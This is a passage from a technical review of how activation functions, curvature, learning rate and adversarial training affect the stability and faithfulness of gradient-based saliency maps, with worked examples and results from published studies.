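It is easier to check what a network has learned from DNA than from photographs, because biologists know many of the short patterns, called motifs, to which proteins bind. Ideally each filter in the first convolutional layer would match one motif. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, found that filter size and max-pooling influence whether this happens. The first layer tends to learn fragments of motifs if later layers can assemble them, and whole motifs if the architecture limits such assembly.

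The activation function can have the same effect without restricting the later layers. Replacing ReLU with an exponential in the first layer only gives more recognisable motifs and more trustworthy attribution maps. The exponential exaggerates differences between strong and weak matches. If a filter's sum is 5 for a motif and 1 for background, the ratio of the outputs is 5 to 1 with ReLU and about 55 to 1 with the exponential. Background then contributes little to the later layers, which fits the view that noise comes from irrelevant features passing forward. But the exponential is also smooth, so the result does not rule out the spectral account.

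*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (2023) used the exponential activation function in a shallow and a deep network. With ReLU, the deep network spreads motifs over many filters, but with the exponential, both networks learn robust motifs in the first layer. *ExplaiNN*, a network design for genomics, adopted the exponential for the same reason. In tests on synthetic sequences, networks with higher predictive performance did not necessarily produce more interpretable attributions, so choosing an activation function by accuracy alone can miss differences in interpretability.

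## Curvature, weight decay and learning rate

The stability of the input gradient depends on the curvature of the network's function. Training affects that curvature through the activation functions, the size of the weights and the learning rate.

### How curvature limits changes in the gradient

The input Hessian H of an output f is the matrix of second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one feature changes as another feature moves. For a small change δ in the input,

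∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ.

For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁x₂, the slope with respect to x₂ is 3x₁, so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises that slope by 0.3. Over a longer step the Hessian can vary, but the gradient changes by at most the length of the step times the Hessian's largest norm along it.

Bhusal and colleagues work out this limit for a network with a single unit. Suppose the unit uses SoftPlus, the smoothed ReLU from the previous section, so that f(x) = SoftPlus(w · x). Its gradient is σ(βw · x)w, where σ is the logistic function. Differentiating again gives

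H = βσ(1 − σ) wwᵀ.

The product σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4, and the norm of wwᵀ is ‖w‖², so

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (β/4) ‖w‖² ‖δ‖.

With β = 10 and a weight norm of 2, the factor in front of ‖δ‖ is 10, so a step of length 0.1 can change the gradient by up to 1. With a weight norm of 1, the factor is 2.5 and the limit for the same step is 0.25. The gradient's norm is at most ‖w‖, so the limit falls from 50 to 25 per cent of that maximum. The corresponding bound for Integrated Gradients also contains the activation's slope and grows with the distance from the baseline.

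A single unit's gradient is always a multiple of w. It can grow or shrink but never changes direction, and because software rescales saliency maps for display, the map would look the same for every input. A visible change needs at least two units. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use this example:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2).

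At (0.01, 0) both units are active and the gradient is (1.41, 0). At (0, 0.02) only the first unit is active and the gradient is (0.71, 0.71). The points are 0.022 apart and the output is 0.014 at both, yet the second input's share of the gradient rises from zero to half.

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists, because the gradient changes only at the kinks, where it jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore derive a separate bound for a path along which the output stays constant. This bound depends on the number of kinks the path crosses and on the product of the layers' weight norms.

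### Attacks on saliency maps

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that changes to an image too small to see can drastically alter its attribution map without affecting the predicted class. The attack changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the map less like the original. It repeats this 300 times, keeping each pixel within a set distance of its starting value. Of the resulting images that keep the original class, it returns the one whose map changed most. Different versions of the attack lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels, move the map's centre of mass, or shift attribution to a chosen region.

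Ghorbani and colleagues attacked input gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, had labelled correctly. All three methods were vulnerable. Because second derivatives vanish in a ReLU network, the attack had no slope to follow, so they replaced ReLU with SoftPlus while constructing the images. The altered images also worked against the original ReLU network.

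This attack only had to preserve the predicted class, so the change in the map might have reflected a real change in the network's other outputs. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, largely ruled that out. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution, g the vector of outputs and γ the weight given to keeping the outputs constant. In one case, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They ran the search on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six attribution methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP. The VGG-16 network kept its classification every time, and its outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

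Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the gradient's direction changes sharply over a short distance along the surface, the surface is strongly curved. For a SoftPlus network, they proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most βC times the length of the shortest path along the surface, where C depends on the weights. That path can be much longer than the straight line between the two images, which is one reason images that look identical can have very different maps.

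As a defence, they proposed replacing ReLU with SoftPlus after training, only for computing the explanation. A β of around 1 restored the original maps of manipulated images. For a single ReLU unit, this replacement is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and a particular noise distribution. It needs one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50, but it shares SmoothGrad's drawback of explaining a smoothed function instead of the network that made the prediction.

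### Three remedies during training

Lowering the curvature during training avoids this mismatch. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) tested three ways to do so. The first two, weight decay and smoother activation functions, are motivated by an upper bound they proved on the norm of the Hessian of a fully connected network. The bound grows with the weight norms of all layers and with the curvature of the activation function. The third method adds the squared norm of the Hessian to the loss.

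Computing that norm exactly takes one backward pass per input value, which is 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) compares its own method with these remedies, but applies the exact penalty only to three small tabular datasets. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the norm using a random vector v whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient of v · ∇g is Hv, and the average of ‖Hv‖² over many draws of v equals the sum of the squared entries of H. A single draw had an error of only about 6 per cent.

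They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 once for each combination of settings. To measure stability, they added random noise to the test images and correlated the gradient maps from before and after. The table gives results for the strongest noise, which had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range.

| Activation | Weight decay | Hessian penalty | Accuracy (per cent) | Correlation of maps | Hessian norm |
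|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | none | 85.8 | 0.32 | not defined |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | none | 88.6 | 0.45 | not defined |
| ReLU | 0.005 | none | 86.1 | 0.62 | not defined |
| ReLU | 0.01 | none | 81.4 | 0.64 | not defined |
| SoftPlus, β = 10 | none | none | 85.6 | 0.34 | 504 |
| SoftPlus, β = 1 | none | none | 85.6 | 0.61 | 59 |
| SoftPlus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | none | 88.8 | 0.49 | 92 |
| SoftPlus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | 88.2 | 0.73 | 18 |
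| SoftPlus, β = 10 | 0.005 | none | 86.1 | 0.64 | 9.5 |
| SoftPlus, β = 10 | none | 0.00001 | 85.6 | 0.84 | 8.5 |

All three remedies made the maps more stable, and moderate settings reduced accuracy little or not at all. The Hessian norm only partly predicts stability, since the networks in the last two rows have similar norms and accuracy but correlations of 0.64 and 0.84. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. Halving every logit, for example, also halves its gradient and Hessian, but leaves the rescaled map unchanged. A map's appearance depends on the ratio of the curvature to the length of the gradient, and the direct penalty seems to reduce this ratio more effectively than weight decay does.

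These correlations measure stability under random noise, but the original aim was to protect against deliberate manipulation. An attacker looks for the worst direction, so the correlations may overstate that protection.

Combining all three remedies raised the correlation of gradient maps from 0.32 to 0.73 and that of Integrated Gradients maps from 0.53 to 0.82. Guided backpropagation and LRP were already the most stable methods on the unprotected network, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.91. But the LRP rule in this experiment passes back only positive contributions, so its maps hardly depend on the class. The same is true of guided backpropagation maps, so this stability is not evidence that either method is faithful.

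Smoothing the activation also has limits. SoftPlus returns ln(2)/β for an input of 0, and after n layers that each apply only SoftPlus the value is ln(n + 1)/β. With β = 0.1 and ten layers it is 24, and it grows without limit as β approaches zero. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) corrects this by subtracting a constant so that zero always maps to zero:

centred SoftPlus(x) = SoftPlus(x) − ln(2)/β.

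As β approaches zero, the centred function approaches the line x/2, which has no curvature. As β grows, the function approaches ReLU. Training can therefore adjust β like any other parameter and set the curvature anywhere between these extremes.

### When smaller weights do not mean lower curvature

The theoretical case for weight decay rests on an upper bound that is far above the actual curvature. For six layers that each have a weight norm of 30, the bound exceeds 10¹⁷, whereas the SoftPlus network with an average norm of 30 had a measured Hessian norm of 504. Weight decay can therefore reduce the bound without reducing the network's curvature.

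The weights of a ReLU network can shrink without changing its function. For example, in v × ReLU(wx) with w = 2 and v = ½, setting both weights to 1 gives the same output for every x, but the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, falls from 4.25 to 2. Once the layers are balanced in this way, reducing the sum further requires a smaller product of the weights, which flattens the function. Strong weight decay can therefore lower curvature, but the total size of the weights is a poor measure of how much it has fallen.

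SoftPlus networks allow a similar exchange between β and the weights. A network with β = 10 computes the same function as one with β = 1 whose first-layer weights are ten times larger and last-layer weights ten times smaller, with the biases adjusted to match. Training could thus undo the smoothing, but it did not in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments. Without weight decay, the average weight norm stayed between 28 and 30 for all values of β, while the Hessian norm fell from 504 to 39.

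Batch normalisation weakens the argument further. Because it rescales each neuron's values, doubling the weights just before it does not change the output. Weight decay on those weights therefore does not directly limit the function, but it does affect training. Halving the weights leaves the loss unchanged but doubles its derivative with respect to them, so the next step is twice as large, and four times as large relative to the length of the weights. By shrinking the weights, weight decay thus acts much like a higher learning rate. The CIFAR-10 network in the table had no batch normalisation, so its results may not carry over to networks such as ResNet-50.

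### Why a large learning rate favours flat solutions

The learning rate affects a different curvature, that of the loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction in the space of weights is roughly ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to

θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.005, training can settle in valleys with a curvature of up to 400. With a learning rate of 0.5, the limit is 4, and in a valley with higher curvature each step overshoots by more than the last until the weights leave the valley. Researchers call training close to this limit the edge of stability.

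Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that solutions that are flat in this sense also have stable attributions. One unit s(w · x), where s is its activation function, shows the link. Its derivative with respect to the weights is s′x and its derivative with respect to the input is s′w, so

‖∇ₓf‖² = (‖w‖² / ‖x‖²) × ‖∇_w f‖².

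At a flat minimum, the outputs respond weakly to changes in the weights. This equation implies that they also respond weakly to changes in the input, unless the weights are large compared with the input. For deep networks, the equation becomes an inequality in which c(x), a sum of similar ratios over all layers, replaces ‖x‖²/‖w‖².

So far this limits only the slopes. Mehrpanah and colleagues get from slopes to curvature by explaining the log-probability instead of the logit. With two classes and a logit difference u, the Hessian of log p₁ is

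−p₁p₂ ∇u∇uᵀ + p₂ ∇²u.

The first term depends only on slopes, so it is present even in a ReLU network, where the Hessian of a logit is zero almost everywhere. They neglect the second term because p₂ is close to zero for a confident prediction, but this reason is insufficient because the first term also contains p₂. The second term does vanish inside each linear region of a ReLU network, but not at the kinks.

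The full argument assumes that training is close to convergence at a constant learning rate, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises. Part of the derivation uses squared error in place of cross-entropy. The conclusion holds on average and cannot be used to rank individual networks.

The assumption about c(x) matters most, because flatness, like weight size, can change while the function stays the same. For example, v × ReLU(wx) is the same function when w = 2 and v = ½ as when both weights are 1, but the second solution is flatter. At x = 1, the squared derivatives with respect to the two weights add up to 4.25 in the first case and 2 in the second. In support of the assumption, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that c(x) rose with the learning rate in a three-layer perceptron trained on MNIST. They did not report the same check for the large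 networks in their main experiments.

### The effect of the learning rate on ResNet-50

The main experiment used the ten classes of Imagenette. The researchers used an attack to search for the small input change that turned the gradient map furthest from its original direction. They measured sensitivity as 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the original and changed maps, minus a small deduction for any change in the outputs. They trained the ordinary ResNet-50 with a learning rate of 0.005 and compared it with a network trained at 0.5 and several alternatives trained at 0.005. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped every run at the same training loss.

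The next section covers two alternatives, penalising the size of the input gradient and adversarial training. A third, sharpness-aware minimisation, searches for flat solutions directly. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

| Training | Accuracy (per cent) | Sensitivity | Cost of a training step |
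|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.005 | 77 | 0.61 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.5 | 83 | 0.10 | the same |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84 | 0.11 | about four times as long |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | two forward and two backward passes |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 | 0.30 | two forward and two backward passes |
| SoftPlus during training, β = 1 | 75 | 0.10 | the same as ordinary training |
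| SoftPlus swapped in after training, β = 1 | 10 | 0.00 | the same as ordinary training |

Raising the learning rate cut the average sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, or from about 36 degrees to 6. The higher rate matched the penalty on the input gradient in roughly a quarter of the training time and gained six points of accuracy over the baseline. The accuracy gain suggests that 0.005 was too low a learning rate for this network, so someone who already uses a well-chosen rate should expect a smaller improvement. The alternatives ran at the low rate because several diverged at higher ones.

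The last row shows that a perfect stability score can mean very little. After SoftPlus replaced ReLU in the trained network, the network's maps hardly changed under attack, but it classified no better than chance. When people use the swap only for explanations, the original network still makes the predictions. Here, however, the stable map would describe a function that can no longer distinguish the classes.

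None of the runs behind these results used weight decay. When Mehrpanah and colleagues added it, they found that it affected curvature far less than training near the edge of stability did.

Other attribution methods also became more stable on Imagenette. The sensitivity of Grad-CAM fell from 0.22 to 0.05 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.10 to 0.05. Under random noise, the sensitivity of input gradients fell less, from 0.23 to 0.15, and Grad-CAM became slightly less stable. On CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a ResNet-18's gradients from 0.35 to 0.24 but raised that of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14. Also on CIFAR-10, the penalty on the input gradient (0.57) and sharpness-aware minimisation (0.45) did worse than ordinary training. SoftPlus did best among the networks trained with the remedy in place, at 0.08.

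The direction of the effect is fairly consistent for input gradients, but its size is uncertain. Sensitivity varied widely between images, with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.54 for the baseline. The statistical tests compared 500 images per setting, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. A higher learning rate is not always better, because the largest rates at which ResNet-50 could still train made its maps less stable again.

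### Attention maps

A single large learning rate made training unstable in a vision transformer, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final layer. The baseline rate was 0.001. With the larger rates, accuracy on Imagenette rose from 67 to 73 per cent and the sensitivity of the input gradient fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

Maps made from the attention weights did not improve. Softmax makes these weights positive and sum to one, and a large learning rate tends to enlarge its input scores. If the scores of two patches differ by d, the first patch receives a share σ(kd) of the attention, where k is the scale of the scores. When a small change in the image moves d from −0.1 to 0.1, this share rises from 0.48 to 0.52 if k = 1, but from 0.12 to 0.88 if k = 20. A larger scale therefore makes attention more selective, but also more sensitive to small changes in the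 image.

The theoretical result behind this uses entropy, which is highest when attention is spread evenly over all patches. The lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further an attack can in principle move its attention weights. In the experiment, the large learning rate lowered the average entropy from 5.26 to 5.03, out of a maximum of 5.27. The sensitivity of attention rollout rose from 0.12 to 0.35, while the sensitivity of the last layer's attention alone stayed at 0.14.

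To test whether normalisation was responsible, they replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one. The large learning rate then lowered the sensitivity of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17 and of last-layer attention from 0.47 to 0.33. But maps that combine attention with gradients became less stable. The benefit also appeared only when the new attention used the GELU activation, so removing the normalisation is not enough by itself.

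The baseline's softmax attention maps were stable largely because they were almost uniform. A map that gives every patch nearly the same score has little room to change under attack, but it also cannot show which patches the network relied on. The large learning rate produced more selective maps that were easier to manipulate. The experiment did not test whether either kind of map was faithful.

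## Adversarial training and penalties on the input gradient

Adversarial training and gradient penalties shrink the input gradient, whereas the remedies in the previous section make it change more slowly. Adversarial training began as a defence against attackers, who can make a standard network misclassify most images with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. It trains the network on images altered in this way, which also makes the input gradients look much less noisy.

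### From a worst-case search to a penalty

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

Here x is a training image, y its label, L the loss, δ a change to the image and ε the largest size allowed for δ. The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent approximates it by taking several steps that raise the loss and bringing δ back within ε after each one. Bhusal and colleagues took 40 steps for every weight update on CIFAR-10, which makes training many times slower.

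For a small budget, a linear approximation gives the maximum directly. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

If each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the loss rises by ε Σ|gᵢ|. If the limit of ε applies to the Euclidean length of δ instead, the worst change points along g and the loss rises by ε√(Σgᵢ²). For the gradient (3, 4), the first change is (ε, ε) and raises the loss by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The second is (0.6ε, 0.8ε) and raises it by 1.8ε + 3.2ε = 5ε. Adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient, where size is the sum of absolute values under the first limit and the Euclidean length under the second.

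The pixel budget favours sparse gradients. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same Euclidean length, so the Euclidean penalty is 5ε for both, but the pixel penalty is 7ε for the first and 5ε for the second. Small entries also affect the pixel penalty more. Replacing (4, 0.1) with (4, 0) lowers the pixel penalty by 0.1ε but the Euclidean penalty by only about 0.001ε, so the Euclidean penalty does little to shrink faint background scores.

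Sparsity of this kind can change which features the network relies on. Suppose that x₂ = 0.8x₁ throughout the data and that a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to return x₁. This holds for any weights with w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. If we apply each penalty to the function's gradient, (w₁, w₂), the pixel penalty is smallest at (1, 0), which ignores x₂, while the Euclidean penalty is smallest at about (0.61, 0.49), which uses both features.

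The same example helps explain an odd observation in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026). As the pixel budget shrinks towards zero, the saliency maps approach a sparse map, but at exactly zero, which is ordinary training, they are noisy. In the linear example, any positive pixel penalty, however small, selects (1, 0), while without a penalty the solution is not unique. Similarly, in the paper's theory, adversarial training with a small budget selects among the most accurate possible classifiers by weighing accuracy, complexity and the average sum of absolute gradients.

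*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) shows that the error of the linear approximation is at most λε²/2 for a change of Euclidean length ε, where λ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The equivalence between adversarial training and a gradient penalty fails when the budget is large or the function is strongly curved. The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas most saliency maps show the gradient of a logit. Adversarial training therefore constrains the arbitrary shift common to all logits no more than ordinary cross-entropy does.

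### Choosing the penalty

If adversarial training amounts to a gradient penalty, one could add the penalty to the loss and skip the search. Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2018 to improve both robustness and interpretability. Gong and colleagues went the other way and asked which limit on δ corresponds to a desired penalty. Their derivation uses a standard tool of convex analysis, the Fenchel conjugate, and gives pairs such as these:

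| Limit on the change δ | Penalty on the gradient g | Intended effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| each pixel changes by at most ε | ε Σ\|gᵢ\| | few pixels with nonzero scores |
| the change within each patch has length at most ε | ε times the sum of the patches' gradient lengths | few patches with nonzero scores |
| changes beyond ε₁ in a pixel incur a quadratic cost | ε₁ Σ\|gᵢ\| + ε₂ Σgᵢ² (elastic net) | sparse and more stable |

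They also derived a version that penalises gradients outside the regions people look at. This idea belongs with the section on training a network on its own explanations.

When Gong and colleagues added the penalty directly to the loss, the maps stayed unstructured. They attributed this to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Another possible reason is that a direct penalty acts only at the training image, while the adversarial search also finds steep slopes nearby when the slope at the image is small. Direct penalties do not always fail, though. In the previous section's comparison with large learning rates, a direct penalty made ResNet-50's maps on Imagenette about as stable as the best alternative did.

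### Gradients that look meaningful

Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2019 that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful to people, while those of standard networks look like noise. Researchers call the meaningful ones perceptually aligned gradients. They usually demonstrate the difference by repeatedly changing a photograph in the direction that raises the score of another class. The photograph begins to resemble the other class if the network was adversarially trained, but only becomes grainy if the network is a standard one.

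Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that perceptually aligned gradients do not require adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input and so makes the prediction provably constant within some distance of that input. Their ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise. When they altered photographs by following its averaged gradient, the photographs came to resemble the target class. More noise tended to produce one coherent object rather than scattered fragments. SmoothGrad computes the same averaged gradient, but here the averaging is part of the classifier. They judged all these comparisons by eye.

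A linear classifier suggests why robustness and meaningful gradients might go together. If the sign of w · x decides the class, the smallest change that reverses the decision has length |w · x| / ‖w‖. For images of a given length, this is largest when the gradient w points in the same direction as the image or the opposite direction, so the most robust classifier has a gradient that looks like the image or its negative. Etmann and colleagues (2019) linked robustness to this alignment in neural networks, mainly on small datasets such as MNIST.

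### Alignment with the data

A more general explanation starts from the idea that natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. At each image, the tangent space contains the directions of small changes that keep the image realistic. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed that attributions look structured to the extent that they lie in this space. They measured

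‖projection of the attribution onto the tangent space‖ / ‖attribution‖,

which is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

The manifold of real photographs is unknown, so one task used digits made by a generative model with ten adjustable numbers, which exactly determine the tangent space at each 1,024-pixel digit. A random vector would score about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1. For a standard network, the input gradient averaged 0.31 and gradient times input averaged 0.40. For an adversarially trained network, the input gradient averaged 0.68. Adversarial training also improved alignment on the other tasks, for which the manifold had to be estimated. During ordinary training, alignment rose quickly and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training prevented the decline.

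People seem to see this alignment. In 600 comparisons of two attributions for the same digit, participants chose the better aligned one as more structured 315 times and the other 143 times. But Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured and has nothing to do with the network. They treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. If the aim is faithfulness, it is debatable whether alignment is even necessary, because a network may respond to unrealistic changes, and a map that leaves those responses out is incomplete.

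Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that the relevant surface is narrower. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none. Responding to the distractor does not help classification, and they prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie on the signal manifold. They also prove that alignment and robustness are equivalent. Small random noise u with standard deviation σ changes the output by about g · u, where g is now the gradient of the output. The average squared change is σ²‖g‖². If only the off-manifold component of the noise is added, the average is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the off-manifold component of g. Dividing the second average by the first gives the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold.

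The penalty in robust training treats all directions alike, so it does not by itself explain why robust training should remove the off-manifold part of the gradient in particular. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the classification loss, which does not depend on the off-manifold part. For example, suppose x₂ is 0 in all the data. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ then make the same predictions on the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 5). The penalty can remove the 5 without affecting the fit, while reducing the 1 would make the predictions worse.

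Their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern for gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training. As they strengthened the robustness term, at first sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. With a still stronger term, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients most resembled those of a generative model of the data when the robustness term had intermediate strength. A very robust network can therefore have worse-looking gradients than a moderately robust one. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about the two loss terms is not a proof and that the generative model is only a stand-in for the best possible classifier.

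Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained networks only on unaltered images and added a loss term that rewards a small angle between each class's input gradient and a reference direction. They obtained the best reference directions from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, by subtracting its direction towards realistic images in general from its direction towards realistic images of the class. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

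| Training | Accuracy on intact images (per cent) | Accuracy under attack (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradients aligned with the diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 |
| Gradients pointing towards one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget | 86.8 | 60.8 |

Ganz and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients imply robustness, but the third row makes this less clear. Its reference direction runs from the current image to a single, arbitrarily chosen image of the class. This is a crude representation of the class, yet it gave most of the benefit. Such directions change slowly from one image to the next, so some of the robustness may come from smooth gradients rather than meaningful ones.

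### Whether the highest-ranked pixels matter

A gradient that looks like the object need not mark the pixels that the prediction depends on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with DiffROAR, a variant of the remove-and-retrain test. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the input gradient and made two altered datasets. One kept only the top k per cent of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom k per cent, with zeros elsewhere. They then trained a new network on each and computed

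DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k per cent − accuracy with the bottom k per cent.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

Shah and colleagues applied the test to multilayer perceptrons and ResNets on four datasets, with five runs per setting. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40 per cent. A standard perceptron scored no better than chance for most values of k on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but its score was positive on photographs of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks scored well on all four datasets, and larger budgets raised their scores. On the house numbers, with k at 10 per cent, the adversarially trained perceptrons scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage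 points higher than the standard one.

Like every test that retrains, DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to a new network. To apply the result to the original network, Shah and colleagues rely on evidence that networks of similar architecture learn similar classifiers. The shape of the retained region can also reveal the class, and subtracting the bottom score removes this effect only if both masks reveal the same amount about the class.

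Gong and colleagues applied DiffROAR to EfficientNet, another image classifier, on Imagenette and averaged its score over nine values of k and three initialisations. They measured sparsity by the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have scores of the same size and approaches 1 if a single pixel has the entire score. The table shows their results for the pixel budget.

| Training | DiffROAR (points) | Gini index | Accuracy (per cent) |
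|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.81 | 0.47 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 2.95 | 0.57 | 90.5 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.62 | 84.1 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.10 | 1.97 | 0.66 | 78.9 |

Sparsity kept rising with the budget, but DiffROAR rose and then fell almost to its starting level, so a sparser map is not necessarily a more accurate one. The best elastic net version reached a DiffROAR of 3.24 with an accuracy of 87.7 per cent, and the patch penalty fell to 0.40 at its strongest setting. The differences are small and do not match the steady rise that Shah and colleagues saw, but they fit the finding of Srinivas and colleagues that an intermediate amount of robustness works best.

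### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

To avoid the problems of retraining, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew the relevant part of each image. Each image consists of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes.

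Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on new images. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of the predictions, so the predictions depended on the digit. The input gradients of the standard networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. This was true of both a perceptron and a ResNet-18.

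The researchers suspected that the gradient for an image marks every place where a digit could appear, even places where digits appear only in other images. They call this feature leakage. To test for it, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always in the top block. The standard networks' gradients now highlighted the digit and not the null block, although the null block had not changed.

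They then proved that leakage can occur in a simpler setting. An input consists of d blocks of numbers. In each example, one of the first d/2 blocks contains the signal, a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. All blocks also contain a little noise, and the last d/2 blocks never contain a signal. The theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. It considers maximum-margin classifiers, those that make the smallest value of label times output over the data as large as possible for a given size of weights. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a classifier of this type. Shah and colleagues proved that at least one of them has the following gradient at every example:

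- the same nonzero length on each of the first d/2 blocks;
- zero on each of the last d/2 blocks.

The gradient thus shows where a signal can occur, but not where it is in the current example. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, not that training finds it. In an experiment with ten single-number blocks and 10,000 hidden neurons, a network with standard training did behave this way, spreading its gradient equally over the five possible positions. When the same architecture was trained adversarially, with perturbations of up to 0.35 per number, its gradient highlighted only the position that held the signal.

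A short calculation shows how robustness can stop the leakage. Let the input be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the signal in second position, and leave out the five numbers that never matter. The sum of the five numbers classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker who lowers each number by 0.35 reduces the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and reverses the decision. To resist this, a network can ignore small values:

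r(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)].

After the same attack, the second number is 0.65 and contributes 0.30, and the other four contribute nothing, so the decision doesn't change. At the original input, the function is sensitive only to the second number, so its gradient is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The robust function has a cleaner gradient because it no longer responds to weak evidence in the empty positions.

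Both gradients are correct derivatives. The sum would change if a small value appeared in the first position, and a standard BlockMNIST network would presumably respond to the beginnings of a digit in the null block. The mistake is to interpret this sensitivity as a contribution to the current prediction.

Gong and colleagues found a similar improvement on synthetic images that contain a distinguishing feature, a cue to the object's location and an uninformative background. A standard ResNet-34's map marked the location cue more clearly than the distinguishing feature. With the pixel budget, the map's recall of the distinguishing pixels rose from 44 to 65 per cent, and its precision from 16 to 31 per cent. When the location cue also counted as correct, both measures fell slightly, because the sparser maps tended to omit it.

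### Maps of brain activity

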